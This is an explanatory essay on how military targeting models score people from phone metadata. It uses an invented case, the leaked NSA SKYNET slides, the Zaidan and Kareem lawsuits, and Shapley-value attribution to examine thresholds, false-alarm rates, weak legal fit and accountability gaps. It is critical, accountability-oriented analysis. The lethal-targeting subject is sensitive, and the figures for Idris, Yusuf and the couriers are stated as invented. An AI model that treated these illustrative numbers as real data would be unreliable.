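# Explaining Why a Military Targeting Model Selected a Person

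## How a model marks a person as a target

A military targeting model is a statistical program that scores people, phones or places by how closely they resemble known targets. Armed forces turned to such programs because they collect more phone records, drone video and intercepted messages than their analysts can review. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes AI-supported targeting as becoming the norm. Both sides in Ukraine use it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the 2026 war with Iran, confirmed that his forces sifted data with "a variety of advanced AI tools", but said that humans would always decide what to shoot. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israel's army scored people in Gaza with a system named Lavender; the army says that its information systems are merely tools for analysts.

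Armies publish little about the programs that score individuals, so an invented case is the easiest way to see the whole mechanism. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, follows a fictional man who scores seven out of ten, where seven is the cut-off. Idris, the man in the case here, is also fictional, and all the numbers about him are made up.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published military doctrines into four phases of targeting: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones. The second phase mostly determines what happens to Idris.

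### From phone records to a score

Idris is thirty-four and repairs mobile phones in a town where an armed group has many members. An army at war with that group obtains records from the local phone network showing which SIM card was in which handset, which mast it was near, and which numbers it called. These records can lead to errors because they may have gaps, and the registered owner of a SIM card may not be the person who carries it. Someone checking the case later would need the source and dates of each record, and the army's reasons for linking the number to Idris.

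Engineers then reduce the records to features. A feature is one measured item of data that the model uses, such as the number of handsets in which a SIM card appeared over thirty days. For Idris that number is 41, because he tests repaired phones with his own card. A fighter evading surveillance might also produce a high number. The feature doesn't include the reason for the handset changes, so a reviewer also needs the raw records. In Idris's case, they show that each handset appeared once, during shop hours, near the same mast, which looks much more like a repair shop than evasion.

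The model learns which values go with fighters from past examples, each labeled with an answer such as "known member of an armed group". People assign these labels based on captures, informers or earlier strikes, and they make mistakes. *Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration's way of counting casualties in effect treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants. If an army took its labels from such a count, its model would learn to treat the habits of any military-age male who had been near a strike as signs of a fighter. Even with accurate labels, a model trained on one region may do badly in another. A reviewer needs to know where the labels came from, how many there were, and who checked them.

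Training turns the examples into a rule for scoring new people. Airwars names decision trees and random forests (which combine the results of many decision trees) as typical methods. A simple table of points is enough for Idris's case.

| Item | Idris's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, the same for everyone | – | 5 |
| Handsets used with his SIM card in 30 days | 41 | 31 |
| Known fighters' numbers in his call records | 4 | 26 |
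| Night journeys out of town in 30 days | 3 | 12 |
| **Score** | | **74** |

The four fighters are customers, and he travels at night because his supplier's van runs then. His score, which measures how closely he resembles known targets, is 74 out of 100. That would mean a 74 per cent chance that he is a fighter only if somebody had checked people with scores near 74 and found that about 74 in every hundred were fighters.

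People choose the threshold, the score above which the army puts someone forward as a possible target. Suppose the network has 100,000 users, of whom 500 are fighters. With a threshold of 70, the model flags 400 of the fighters and 995 other people. The false alarm rate (the share of non-targets whom the model flags) is only 1 per cent, but precision (the share of flagged people who are fighters) is 400 out of 1,395, or about 29 per cent. If the model flags 250 fighters and about 100 others with a threshold of 90, precision rises to roughly 71 per cent, but the model misses half the fighters.

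A commander can lengthen the target list by lowering the model's threshold. Idris is on the list at a threshold of 70 but not at 90, though nothing about him has changed. An account of why the army selected him therefore has to include the threshold in force that day, who set it, and the error rates at that setting.

### From a score to a strike

An analyst now opens Idris's file. In the Airwars story, the analyst has three minutes, cannot read the local dialect, relies on machine translation, and confirms the rating after skipping part of the evidence. This plausibly illustrates automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Blanchard and Bruun add that speed itself is harmful, since a faster process leaves less time for better information to arrive. In Idris's case, the analyst sees three suspicious entries and no mention of a shop. Someone reviewing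 this step afterwards would want to know what the screen displayed, how long the file stayed open, and how often the same analyst rejected a nomination. If the analyst had rejected none in 300 files, the review was probably a formality.

The file then goes to a commander, who must also weigh the expected harm to bystanders. Summaries written along the way can easily turn "scored 74 against a threshold of 70" into "member of the armed group", and a commander who reads only those words cannot know how thin the margin was. A reviewer needs the version of the document that the commander read.

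For the strike, the army locates the phone, but Idris may be somewhere else. His SIM card may be in a customer's handset that evening, or his brother may have borrowed the phone. The approval may also be nine days old. The important details here are who last checked the target's identity before the attack, what video or signal they used, and when they checked.

An assessment follows, and perhaps an investigation. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct the decision from its data, model, settings and human approvals, and the audit record is the stored log that makes this possible. The log has to preserve the data as they were at the time, because phone records keep growing and engineers retrain models. The assessment can also feed an error back into the system. If the army wrongly records Idris as a dead fighter, his data become a training example labelled "fighter", and the retrained model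 gives the next phone repairer a higher score.

A log is of little use without people to read it. In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a civilian harm programme that included a centre to collect strike data. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since dismantled the programme, and Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) says the cuts remove the military's capacity to investigate. The Pentagon told ProPublica that it "remains committed" to its responsibilities for civilian harm.

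### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

The program that scored Idris is a decision support system, which is software that informs or proposes a targeting decision that a person formally makes. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. This is close to the Pentagon's definition, which Sari (2026) quotes. Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. Sari's example is Phalanx, an American gun system that has searched for, tracked and engaged threats on its own since 1980.

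The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to promote and clarify the law of war, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, but that those limits are loosening. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) starts from the complaint that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

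The distinction matters because different rules apply to each category. United Nations talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons, and *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) finds that decision support has had comparatively little attention. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, which plainly include autonomous ones. Blanchard and Bruun consider it much less clear that this duty covers software that only proposes targets, though the ICRC argues that a review is due whenever the software influences how an army uses its weapons. A weapons lawyer may therefore never have examined the program that put Idris on the list.

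The timing of legal judgement also differs. The user of an autonomous weapon judges whether an attack is lawful before switching the weapon on, and that judgement may become outdated while the weapon operates. With decision support, a person judges each attack but may rely too heavily on the system's output. People bear the legal duty in both cases. The ICRC told the UN in 2025 that the humans who use a system must comply with the law, and that the system itself cannot do so. It also said that well-designed decision support may reduce civilian harm.

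In practice, a decision support system can also function as an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun point to the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, in which an operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. They also argue that decision support effectively becomes an autonomous weapon when its operators passively approve whatever it recommends. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed an unpublished American targeting doctrine from April 2026. According to their account, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

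### Three questions about one strike

Suppose Idris's family asks why the army killed him. Their question contains at least three separate questions, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to all of them.

- Which criteria does the model use in general?
- Which data produced Idris's score?
- Can anyone reconstruct the strike, from the data to the order to fire?

If the army disclosed that handset changes count for more than anything else across the whole population, it would explain the model's general criteria but not Idris's own score, since another man might reach 74 almost entirely through his calls. The table of points shows where Idris's 74 came from. (With a random forest, nobody can read the points off directly, so dividing up the score takes a separate calculation.) But the table doesn't show how many other repairers and taxi drivers are on the list, or whether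 anyone looked at the breakdown before approving the strike.

A good audit record has the opposite gap, because it can document what the analyst did without explaining the model's score. It might list the model version and the threshold, and show that the analyst opened the file at 14:02 and confirmed it at 14:05. An investigator could rerun the program, get the same score of 74, and still not know why a forest of several hundred trees produced it. Blanchard and Bruun describe two obstacles to accountability that fit this split fairly well. One is the "black box", a program whose outputs people cannot explain. The other is "many hands", the spread of decisions over designers, analysts and commanders, and explaining a program's output does not identify which of them took part in a decision.

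Even if all three answers were complete and correct, the family would still not know whether Idris was someone the army was allowed to attack.

### What the law requires and what a model measures

Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may direct attacks only at fighters, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objects. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) gives the most detailed reading of how this principle applies to individuals in a war against an armed group. It states the ICRC's position and is not binding on any state. It gives two grounds for attacking such a person.

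One ground for attacking a person is membership of an armed group's fighting force. Members of a state's army are comparatively easy to identify by uniform and formal enlistment, but most armed groups have neither, so Melzer defines membership by function. A member is someone with a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities, and can be attacked for as long as that role lasts. Melzer rules out "abstract affiliation, family ties" and other criteria prone to error. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also fight.

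The other ground is direct participation by a civilian, which depends on a specific act. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly, or form an integral part of an operation that does. It must also serve one side of the conflict against the other. The civilian loses protection only while carrying out the act, including while preparing for it and travelling to and from it.

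Both grounds concern what a person does, but the model measures the calls, journeys and handset swaps that tend to accompany it. Better data would not solve this problem. A model that detected contact with the armed group perfectly would correctly flag Idris as a contact, because he does mend fighters' phones. Yet on Melzer's reading, people who only maintain equipment outside specific military operations remain civilians. A thirty-day average is also a poor guide to whether someone is taking part in hostilities now.

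*Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's reading of membership with the one in the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual. Two armies with different ideas of membership would label the same man differently.

Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker must consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. The United States never joined that treaty, and until 2023 its manual denied that such a presumption existed. The revised manual requires commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts object that this goes further than the treaty, whose presumption applies only where there is actual doubt. They also call the rule's status in customary law unsettled. Britain applies the presumption only to "substantial doubt".

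Nobody has set a percentage for the certainty required. Melzer says it depends on the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would cause. A fixed threshold ignores these factors. It treats a man who may be about to attack the same as a man who sleeps at the same address every night and could be watched for another week. With a precision of 29 per cent, about seven in ten people on Idris's list are not fighters, so being on the list seems unlikely to remove doubt about anyone.

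### Attacks on a pattern of behaviour

Idris's file included his name, but armies also attack people they cannot name. During the American drone campaigns, a "personality strike" was an attack on an identified individual, while a "signature strike" hit people of unknown identity who showed characteristics associated with terrorist activity. Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, says that the vast majority were signature strikes. The abstract, as Lawfare reproduced it, cites a 2010 Reuters report that of some 500 "militants" killed by drones since 2008, only 8 per cent ranked high enough that the United States could have known who they were beforehand. It also cites an American official's claim that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. The two figures are compatible, and neither shows how many of the remaining dead were fighters.

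Not knowing a person's name does not by itself make a signature strike unlawful. Melzer accepts that conduct can identify a fighter, for instance when someone has repeatedly taken a direct part in hostilities in support of a group. Men firing a mortar are a lawful target whoever they are. The problem is with weaker signatures, and *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* gives two examples: being seen with weapons at a place known to be frequented by terrorists, and communicating with known terrorists, which Idris does every working day.

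Every score measures how closely a person's data match a pattern, even when the file includes a name. The name lets an analyst check the match against something outside the data. An analyst with Idris's name could ask an informer what he does for a living, or look at the sign above his door. With only a phone number and a score, an analyst has much less to check, and an investigator who arrives after the strike has to begin by finding out who died.

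## SKYNET: scoring phone users in Pakistan, and the journalists who sued

SKYNET was a real program that scored phone users much as the invented model scored Idris. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, ran it on phone records from Pakistan. Its analysts described the method and the test results in twenty top-secret slides, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012). Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked the slides along with other documents, and The Intercept published them as *SKYNET* (2015). Nearly everything outsiders know about the program comes from these slides and a few related documents. Grothoff and Porup (2016) write in *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* that the NSA had not answered their repeated requests for comment by the time they published.

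### Looking for couriers

The analysts wanted to start from "a handful of courier selectors" and find others that behaved similarly. A selector is an identifier, such as a phone number, that the NSA uses to pick out one user. Couriers carry messages by hand for leaders who don't trust phones, and American intelligence had found Osama bin Laden through one the year before.

An obvious way to find a suspect's associates is to follow his calls. The NSA's analysts did without this. They looked for different people who used phones in similar ways, among about 55 million selectors seen in Pakistan that had not left that country or Afghanistan. A user could therefore score highly without ever having called a suspect. (Many people own more than one SIM card, so 55 million selectors are fewer than 55 million people. The calculations below ignore the difference.)

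The program had 80 features for each selector, all calculated from metadata, the records of when, where and with whom someone used a phone. The analysts counted the masts each phone had used and found that couriers travelled more than typical users. Another feature was the average number of incoming voice calls a day. Grothoff and Porup also list swapping SIM cards or handsets, switching a phone off, staying overnight with friends, and travelling in company.

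### From eighty features to one score

For the first detector, the analysts averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other user by how close he came to that average. It worked badly. At a threshold that caught half the couriers, it also flagged 20 per cent of ordinary users, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. This is probably because the average contained no information about anyone except couriers. If couriers and lorry drivers both travel a lot, both will be close to the average.

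The analysts then turned to a random forest, which learns from both groups. The program takes a random part of the training data and builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separates the couriers in that part from the other users. It repeats this with many other random parts. To score a new user, it runs his features through every tree and averages the results.

One tree might first test whether a phone had used more than 40 masts in a month and, if so, whether its owner made fewer than two calls a day. A user who met both conditions would be grouped with training examples that were mostly couriers. If 410 of 500 trees classified him as a courier, his score would be 0.82. These tests and numbers are invented because nobody has published the real trees.

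In Idris's table, 41 handsets added 31 points whatever else he did. A random forest doesn't give each feature a fixed number of points. Its trees can count frequent travel toward the score only for someone who rarely makes calls, so the same number of phone masts may raise one man's score and leave another's unchanged.

### A test with seven couriers

The NSA had seven examples of known couriers to learn from, each a pair of a phone number and a SIM identity. The analysts hid each pair in turn, trained the random forest on the other six and on random users, and checked how highly the hidden pair scored. For comparison, they drew 100,000 selectors at random and assumed that none was a target.

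The main results of the NSA's experiments were these:

| Method | False alarm rate with half the couriers missed | Numbers the NSA already monitored in the top 500 | The same, in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Average of the known couriers, all features | 20% | – | – |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, known couriers and extra examples | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

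The percentages in the last two rows are imprecise because they depend on very few cases. There were only seven couriers, so a threshold that misses half of them sits at about the middle courier's score. The false alarm rate is then the share of the 100,000 random users who scored higher than he did, about 180 users in the first version and 8 in the second. If that one courier had behaved slightly more like an ordinary user, the rate might have been several times higher.

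The extra examples behind the figure of 0.008 per cent raise a different problem, because the analysts chose them partly by how the phones' owners travelled. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in those reports, and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. The forest then learned to treat the same kind of travel as a sign of a courier. The slides contain no sign that anybody checked whether the owners were couriers.

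One of the analysts' own measures got slightly worse when they added the new examples. The mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by each hidden courier's place in the ranking, fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. It depends mostly on places near the top. If the average covers the seven couriers, no hidden courier came first in either version, because a single first place would have made the average at least 1/7.

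Nobody could count the errors among all 55 million selectors, because nobody knew who the couriers were. Instead, the analysts counted how many high scorers were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA had chosen to monitor them. They found 21 in the top 500, where chance would have produced fewer than one, and concluded that they were "on the right track". This result shows that the ranking agreed with the agency's existing suspicions, but those suspicions might be wrong. An innocent man whom the agency already monitored would count as a success on this measure.

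### What happens when targets are rare

Suppose for the moment that the false alarm rates are right. Among 55 million users, 0.18 per cent is 99,000 people, and 0.008 per cent is 4,400. (Grothoff and Porup give 15,000 for the lower rate because they apply it to the whole population of Pakistan, but the program scored only the 55 million.)

Precision also depends on how many real couriers there were, which nobody outside the NSA knows and perhaps nobody inside it did. Take 2,000, a figure invented for this calculation. The program misses half of them and flags the other 1,000, which gives a precision of:

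- at a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, 1,000 / (1,000 + 99,000) = 1 per cent;
- at a false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent, 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,400) = 18.5 per cent.

So even at the better rate, more than four in five of the people flagged would not be couriers. The model that flagged Idris had a much worse false alarm rate, 1 per cent, and still reached a precision of 29 per cent, because one user in 200 in his town was a fighter. Here it is one in 27,500. The result changes a great deal with the assumed number of couriers:

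| Real couriers (invented) | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 18.5% |
| 20,000 | 9.2% | 69% |

This also explains why the analysts accepted missing half the couriers. Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that catching even one more would mean accepting "many thousands of additional false positives". The next courier down the ranking has a more ordinary score, and a great many ordinary people score about the same.

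George Danezis, a security researcher at University College London, pointed out to Grothoff and Porup that an army can raise precision by searching a smaller group, such as people within two calls of known suspects, where couriers should be much more common than in the country at large. Danezis seems to have thought that the extra examples on the slides were such a group. The analysts describe them as training data, but his point about precision still holds. If 50,000 people were within two calls of a suspect and 500 of them were couriers, the program would flag 250 couriers and 0.18 per cent of the others, or 89 people, for a precision of 74 per cent.

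But the rate of 0.18 per cent comes from a test against random Pakistanis. People who live near couriers probably use the same roads and visit the same towns, so more of them will resemble couriers. If the false alarm rate among them were 5 per cent, precision would fall back to about 9 per cent. The comparison group had already affected results for the analysts' first detector, which did reasonably well in early experiments but "much worse" once they compared the couriers with people seen in Pakistan who had not left the region.

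### Ball's criticism of the test

Ball's best-known remark about SKYNET is that the NSA's assessment of its own accuracy was "completely bullshit" if the agency had tested the model on the same records it used for training. The agency did not do this for the couriers. Its analysts left each courier out of the training data before testing whether the model could find him, which is the normal precaution when examples are scarce.

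The analysts trained the forest with 100,000 random selectors as examples of ordinary users, and they measured false alarms on 100,000 random selectors. The slides do not make clear whether these were the same people. If they were, Ball's condition holds for the half of the test that produced the false alarm rate. A random forest can nearly memorise its training examples, so it would rarely give a high score to someone labelled ordinary in training. The false alarm rate among the remaining 54.9 million people could then be far above 0.18 per cent.

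Ball also objected that seven examples are too few, and that a model trained on them would overlook any terrorist who differed statistically from them. This seems right, and it also undermines the miss rate. The test showed that the program could find about half of a small group of couriers when it had already seen the rest. Grothoff and Porup describe the seven as a known cluster. If they had travelled together or followed the same instructions, finding the seventh from the other six would be much easier than finding a stranger who worked for somebody else.

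Grothoff and Porup also object to the sampling, though this objection looks weaker than Ball's. A random draw of 100,000 people breaks up most families and circles of friends, while the seven couriers stay together, so the couriers would look unusually well connected. That would matter if the features measured contacts within the sample. But the analysts could have calculated each user's features from the full records before drawing the sample, and they wrote that they had not traced calls from known numbers.

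One mistake in the test makes the program look worse than it was. The analysts counted all 100,000 random users as non-targets, but with 2,000 couriers in the country, about four of those users would be couriers. One or two of the eight "false alarms" behind the best result might therefore have been correct, though nobody could tell which ones.

### Why Ahmad Zaidan scored so high

Among the selectors that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA's analysts claimed only that he scored highest in this smaller group, though Grothoff and Porup call him the highest-rated target of the whole program. Below his name, the analysts described him as a member of al-Qaeda, a member of the Muslim Brotherhood, and an employee of Al Jazeera. Zaidan denies any association with al-Qaeda.

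Zaidan's job is enough to explain his score. He interviewed leaders of armed groups, including bin Laden, and often travelled to the regions where those groups operated. Couriers for these groups visit the same people and places. The NSA has never released Zaidan's feature values, so nobody outside the agency can tell which of the 80 features counted most, but the title of his slide suggests that his travel interested the analysts.

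Suppose the program had printed Zaidan's leading features (this list is also invented): many phone masts, repeated trips to Peshawar, nights away from home, few outgoing calls. A reviewer could have seen that ordinary travel had produced the score, rather than an intercepted order or a meeting. The reviewer could then have asked who else travels like that, and searching the high scorers for reporters, traders and lorry drivers might have shown how common the pattern was. The list would also have helped someone notice a plainly wrong feature, such as a trip on a day when he was on air in Islamabad.

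The reviewer would not have learned from it why he went to Peshawar, or whether it made sense to judge anybody by comparison with the seven original couriers. It also would have had no bearing on the accusation that he belonged to al-Qaeda. His slide also carries a number from TIDE, the American government's central database of suspected terrorists, so the accusation probably came from an existing file. Someone checking the accusation would have to open that file and find out who wrote the entry and on what evidence.

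The analysts also did not need a list of features to find the innocent explanation, because they had typed "works for Al Jazeera" on the slide, directly below the accusation. A better breakdown of the score would have helped only a reviewer who was willing to treat that job as a reason for doubt.

Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* sets Ball's criticism beside Martin Robbins's view that Zaidan's score was not a failure. Writing in the Guardian, Robbins disputed both The Intercept's account and Grothoff and Porup's. He argued that the program did what its makers asked, because it searched for people closely connected to al-Qaeda who might carry useful information, and Zaidan was one. This is a fair judgement of the model, but it also means that a perfectly accurate courier detector would keep selecting journalists, so a high score cannot by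 itself be evidence that someone works for al-Qaeda.

### Did the scores lead to strikes?

The title of Grothoff and Porup's article suggests that SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people. Their main evidence for a link between metadata and killing is a 2014 remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, that "we kill people based on metadata". Hayden was not talking about SKYNET in particular.

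The slides do not show that a score ever led directly to a strike. The analysts called their findings preliminary and wrote that much remained to be done. Robbins adds that killing couriers on sight would make little sense, because a courier can lead to the person who sent him. Grothoff and Porup cite an estimate that drones killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan from 2004 onwards, far fewer than the 99,000 whom the program would have wrongly flagged at the higher rate. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also concludes that the government was apparently not treating every match as a threat, but cautions that outsiders do not know what the NSA did with the results.

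All this makes an automatic kill list very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a less direct connection. A high score could have been a reason to start monitoring a phone, and what the agency then heard could have been a reason to nominate its owner. Grothoff and Porup concede that they do not know what happened to people after the program flagged them, or whether analysts reviewed each profile. Settling the question would take a record that connects individual scores with later decisions, and no such record is public. Zaidan tried to find out through the courts.

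### 2018: a score is not a place on the list

In March 2017 Zaidan sued the American government together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who worked in Syria. Courthouse News reported that they blamed a flawed algorithm. Both men believed they were on the "Kill List", the informal name for the list of people the government had approved for killing or capture. Under the procedure President Obama set out in 2013, agencies nominated a person, and senior officials discussed and approved the nomination.

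An American federal court hears a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The injury Zaidan and Kareem alleged was being on the list. At the first stage of the case, they only had to describe facts that made this plausible, not prove it.

Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled on 13 June 2018. As the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) explains, she rejected the government's argument that Zaidan could not rely on a leaked secret document. She also accepted, for the purposes of the ruling, that SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist. But she held that this did not make it plausible that he was on the Kill List, because he had alleged nothing that connected SKYNET's list to it. He had not named anyone the United States had attacked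 after SKYNET identified them. Collyer dismissed his claims as speculative, and Zaidan did not appeal.

Critics of Grothoff and Porup's article had pointed to the same missing connection, and only the government could supply it. Because the case ended at this stage, Zaidan never reached discovery, the phase in which each side can demand documents from the other, so he had no way to ask what anyone had done with the leaked slide that named him.

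Kareem did better at first. He had no leaked score, but he described five explosions that had narrowly missed him in Syria between June and August 2016, one of them from what he called a drone-launched Hellfire missile. Collyer found it plausible that the United States had targeted him. She still dismissed three of his six claims as political questions, which courts leave to the president and Congress. In one of the three, Kareem alleged that officials had not complied with Obama's procedure. Collyer found that the procedure set out steps and approvals but no test for adding someone to the list, so a judge had no standard for reviewing officials' decisions. Kareem's constitutional claims survived, including his claim that he was entitled to notice and a hearing before his own government tried to kill him.

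### 2019: state secrets

The two sides then spent two months discussing a settlement. According to a footnote in the opinion in *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al* (Collyer, 2019), the government offered to read a written submission from Kareem and take it into account if anyone had decided to target him or was considering it. He declined, and asked to see the information the government already had so that he could rebut it. His reluctance is understandable, because someone who does not know whether the problem is his travel, his contacts or a mistaken identity can only guess what to deny.

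Kareem next asked for discovery on whether the United States had targeted him and on what facts, what process it had used, and whether it had tried to kill him in the strikes he described. This was close to a request for an audit record. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold information from a lawsuit when disclosure would create a reasonable danger to national security. The acting defence secretary and the director of national intelligence submitted public declarations and classified ones that only the judge could read. They argued that a man who learned he was a target could change his behaviour to escape, and that revealing what the government knew about him could expose its sources and methods.

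Collyer accepted this on 24 September 2019 and dismissed the case. She acknowledged that Kareem's need for the information was "unquestionably strong", but held that the privilege is absolute once the government has properly invoked it, so a court may not weigh it against a plaintiff's constitutional rights. Without the information, Kareem could not prove that he had been a target, and the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

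Kareem had proposed a compromise based on the procedure that American criminal courts use for classified evidence, under which the government can sometimes give the defendant a summary in place of the original. In principle, a summary could explain a targeting decision while hiding how an agency had collected the data. Collyer replied that the procedure applies only to criminal trials. If the United States had prosecuted Kareem for terrorism, it would have had to disclose, with protections, whatever was material to his defence, or drop the charges. He had no right to that disclosure as a civil plaintiff who said that the same government was trying to kill him.

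The ruling does not reveal whether Kareem was on any list, or show that a judge checked the basis for any listing. Collyer reviewed the officials' declarations, and the law on the privilege did not require her to examine the underlying evidence.

### 2021: no standing after all

Kareem appealed to the appeals court in Washington. On 15 January 2021, Henderson (2021) wrote for three judges in *Kareem v. Haspel* that his complaint had never been plausible enough to establish standing. The court cancelled the state secrets dismissal and told the lower court to dismiss the case for lack of standing instead. It did not decide whether the privilege applied or whether the claims raised a political question. No facts established that the missiles were American or that anyone had aimed them at Kareem, according to Klehm's (2021) summary of the decision, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for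 Lack of Standing*.

Henderson reasoned that the Syrian government or its allies were more likely to have caused the explosions. Many armed forces were in Syria in 2016, including Russian, Iranian and Turkish ones, and the places Kareem named were major battlefields. He worked for a news organisation that gave access to rebels' views, two of the strikes hit its office, and the Syrian government had a record of killing journalists. Even if the third missile was an American Hellfire, that would not show Kareem was the target, because it hit one of the organisation's vehicles while he sat in another nearby, and other people were present.

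This is persuasive on the facts in the complaint, because five near misses in a war zone are weak evidence that someone is on an American list. Zaidan, by contrast, had evidence of a score but none of a strike. In both cases, any better evidence was in the government's files, and the plaintiffs needed some of it before a court would let them ask for the rest.

A plaintiff may plead "on information and belief" when the defendant controls the facts, if he states the facts behind that belief. Kareem relied on the explosions themselves, and by the time of the appeal his lawyers described the third only as what "appeared to be" a Hellfire missile. They wrote that it was unclear how anybody could identify who had launched a missile while it was being fired at him. The judges quoted the remark in a footnote and gave the Hellfire allegation little weight.

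## Calculating which data produced a score

The leaked slide showed Zaidan that he had scored highly, but not which of the 80 features had raised his score. If a court had ordered the NSA to tell him, its analysts could not have looked up the answer, because a random forest has no table of points like the one for Idris. They would have had to calculate a feature attribution, which divides a score among the features that produced it. There are several methods for doing this, and they can give different results for the same person.

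### Dividing a score among three signs

Take an invented model that looks for three signs in someone's phone records: frequent SIM swapping (S), travel along a particular route (T), and contact with a number the army has already flagged (C). It gives these scores, all of them made up:

| Signs present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| S | 8 |
| T | 14 |
| C | 20 |
| S and T | 32 |
| S and C | 38 |
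| T and C | 44 |
| S, T and C | 86 |

Yusuf, who is also invented, has all three signs and scores 86, which is 84 points more than someone with none. How many of those 84 points come from SIM swapping?

SIM swapping raises the score from 2 to 8, or 6 points, for a person with no other sign, and from 44 to 86, or 42 points, for a person who already has the other two. Neither number works as a general answer. The three signs together raise the score by 84 points, but their contributions total 36 if each is credited with what it adds on its own, and 144 if each is credited with what it adds to the other two.

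In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the equivalent problem of how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Applied to a score, his method adds the signs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score.

| Order of arrival | S adds | T adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, T, C | 6 | 24 | 54 |
| S, C, T | 6 | 48 | 30 |
| T, S, C | 18 | 12 | 54 |
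| T, C, S | 42 | 12 | 30 |
| C, S, T | 18 | 48 | 18 |
| C, T, S | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| **Average** | **22** | **28** | **34** |

Every row adds up to 84, so the averages do too. The general formula for the contribution of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{A\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|A|!\,(d-|A|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(A\cup\{i\})-v(A)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *d* features, *A* is any group of them that excludes *i*, and *v(A)* is the score when only the features in *A* are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *A* come before *i*. For SIM swapping, the sum is 6/3 + 18/6 + 18/6 + 42/3 = 22.

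*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned this idea into SHAP, now one of the most common attribution methods. The paper proves that only one way of splitting a score into a sum of contributions has three properties. The contributions and the starting score must add up to the real score. A missing feature must have a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its contribution must not fall. The theorem assumes that someone has already decided what "missing" means, and much of the difficulty with the method comes from that decision.

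Yusuf's contributions also don't show how much of his score comes from combinations of signs. The invented model starts at 2, adds 6 for S, 12 for T and 18 for C, then adds 12 for each pair of signs and another 12 for all three together. More than half of the 84 points added to the starting score come from combinations. The Shapley method splits each combination's points evenly among its signs, so SIM swapping gets its own 6 points, half of two pairs and a third of the triple, or 6 + 6 + 6 + 4. The model adds only 6 points for someone whose only sign is SIM swapping, but a reviewer who reads "SIM swapping: 22 points" might think it adds 22 for everyone who swaps SIM cards.

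### Choosing the reference group

So far the comparison has been between Yusuf and a person with no signs. The people or values Yusuf is compared with are the reference group. Suppose a reviewer instead uses a reference group of people who have all been in contact with a flagged number but have neither of the other signs. They score 20, so the remaining 66 points of Yusuf's score can come only from S and T.

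If S arrives first, it adds 18 and T then adds 48. If T arrives first, it adds 24 and S then adds 42. The averages are 30 for S, 36 for T and 0 for C.

| Reference group | Starting score | S | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signs | 2 | 22 | 28 | 34 |
| All have contact | 20 | 30 | 36 | 0 |
| Half of each | 11 | 26 | 32 | 17 |

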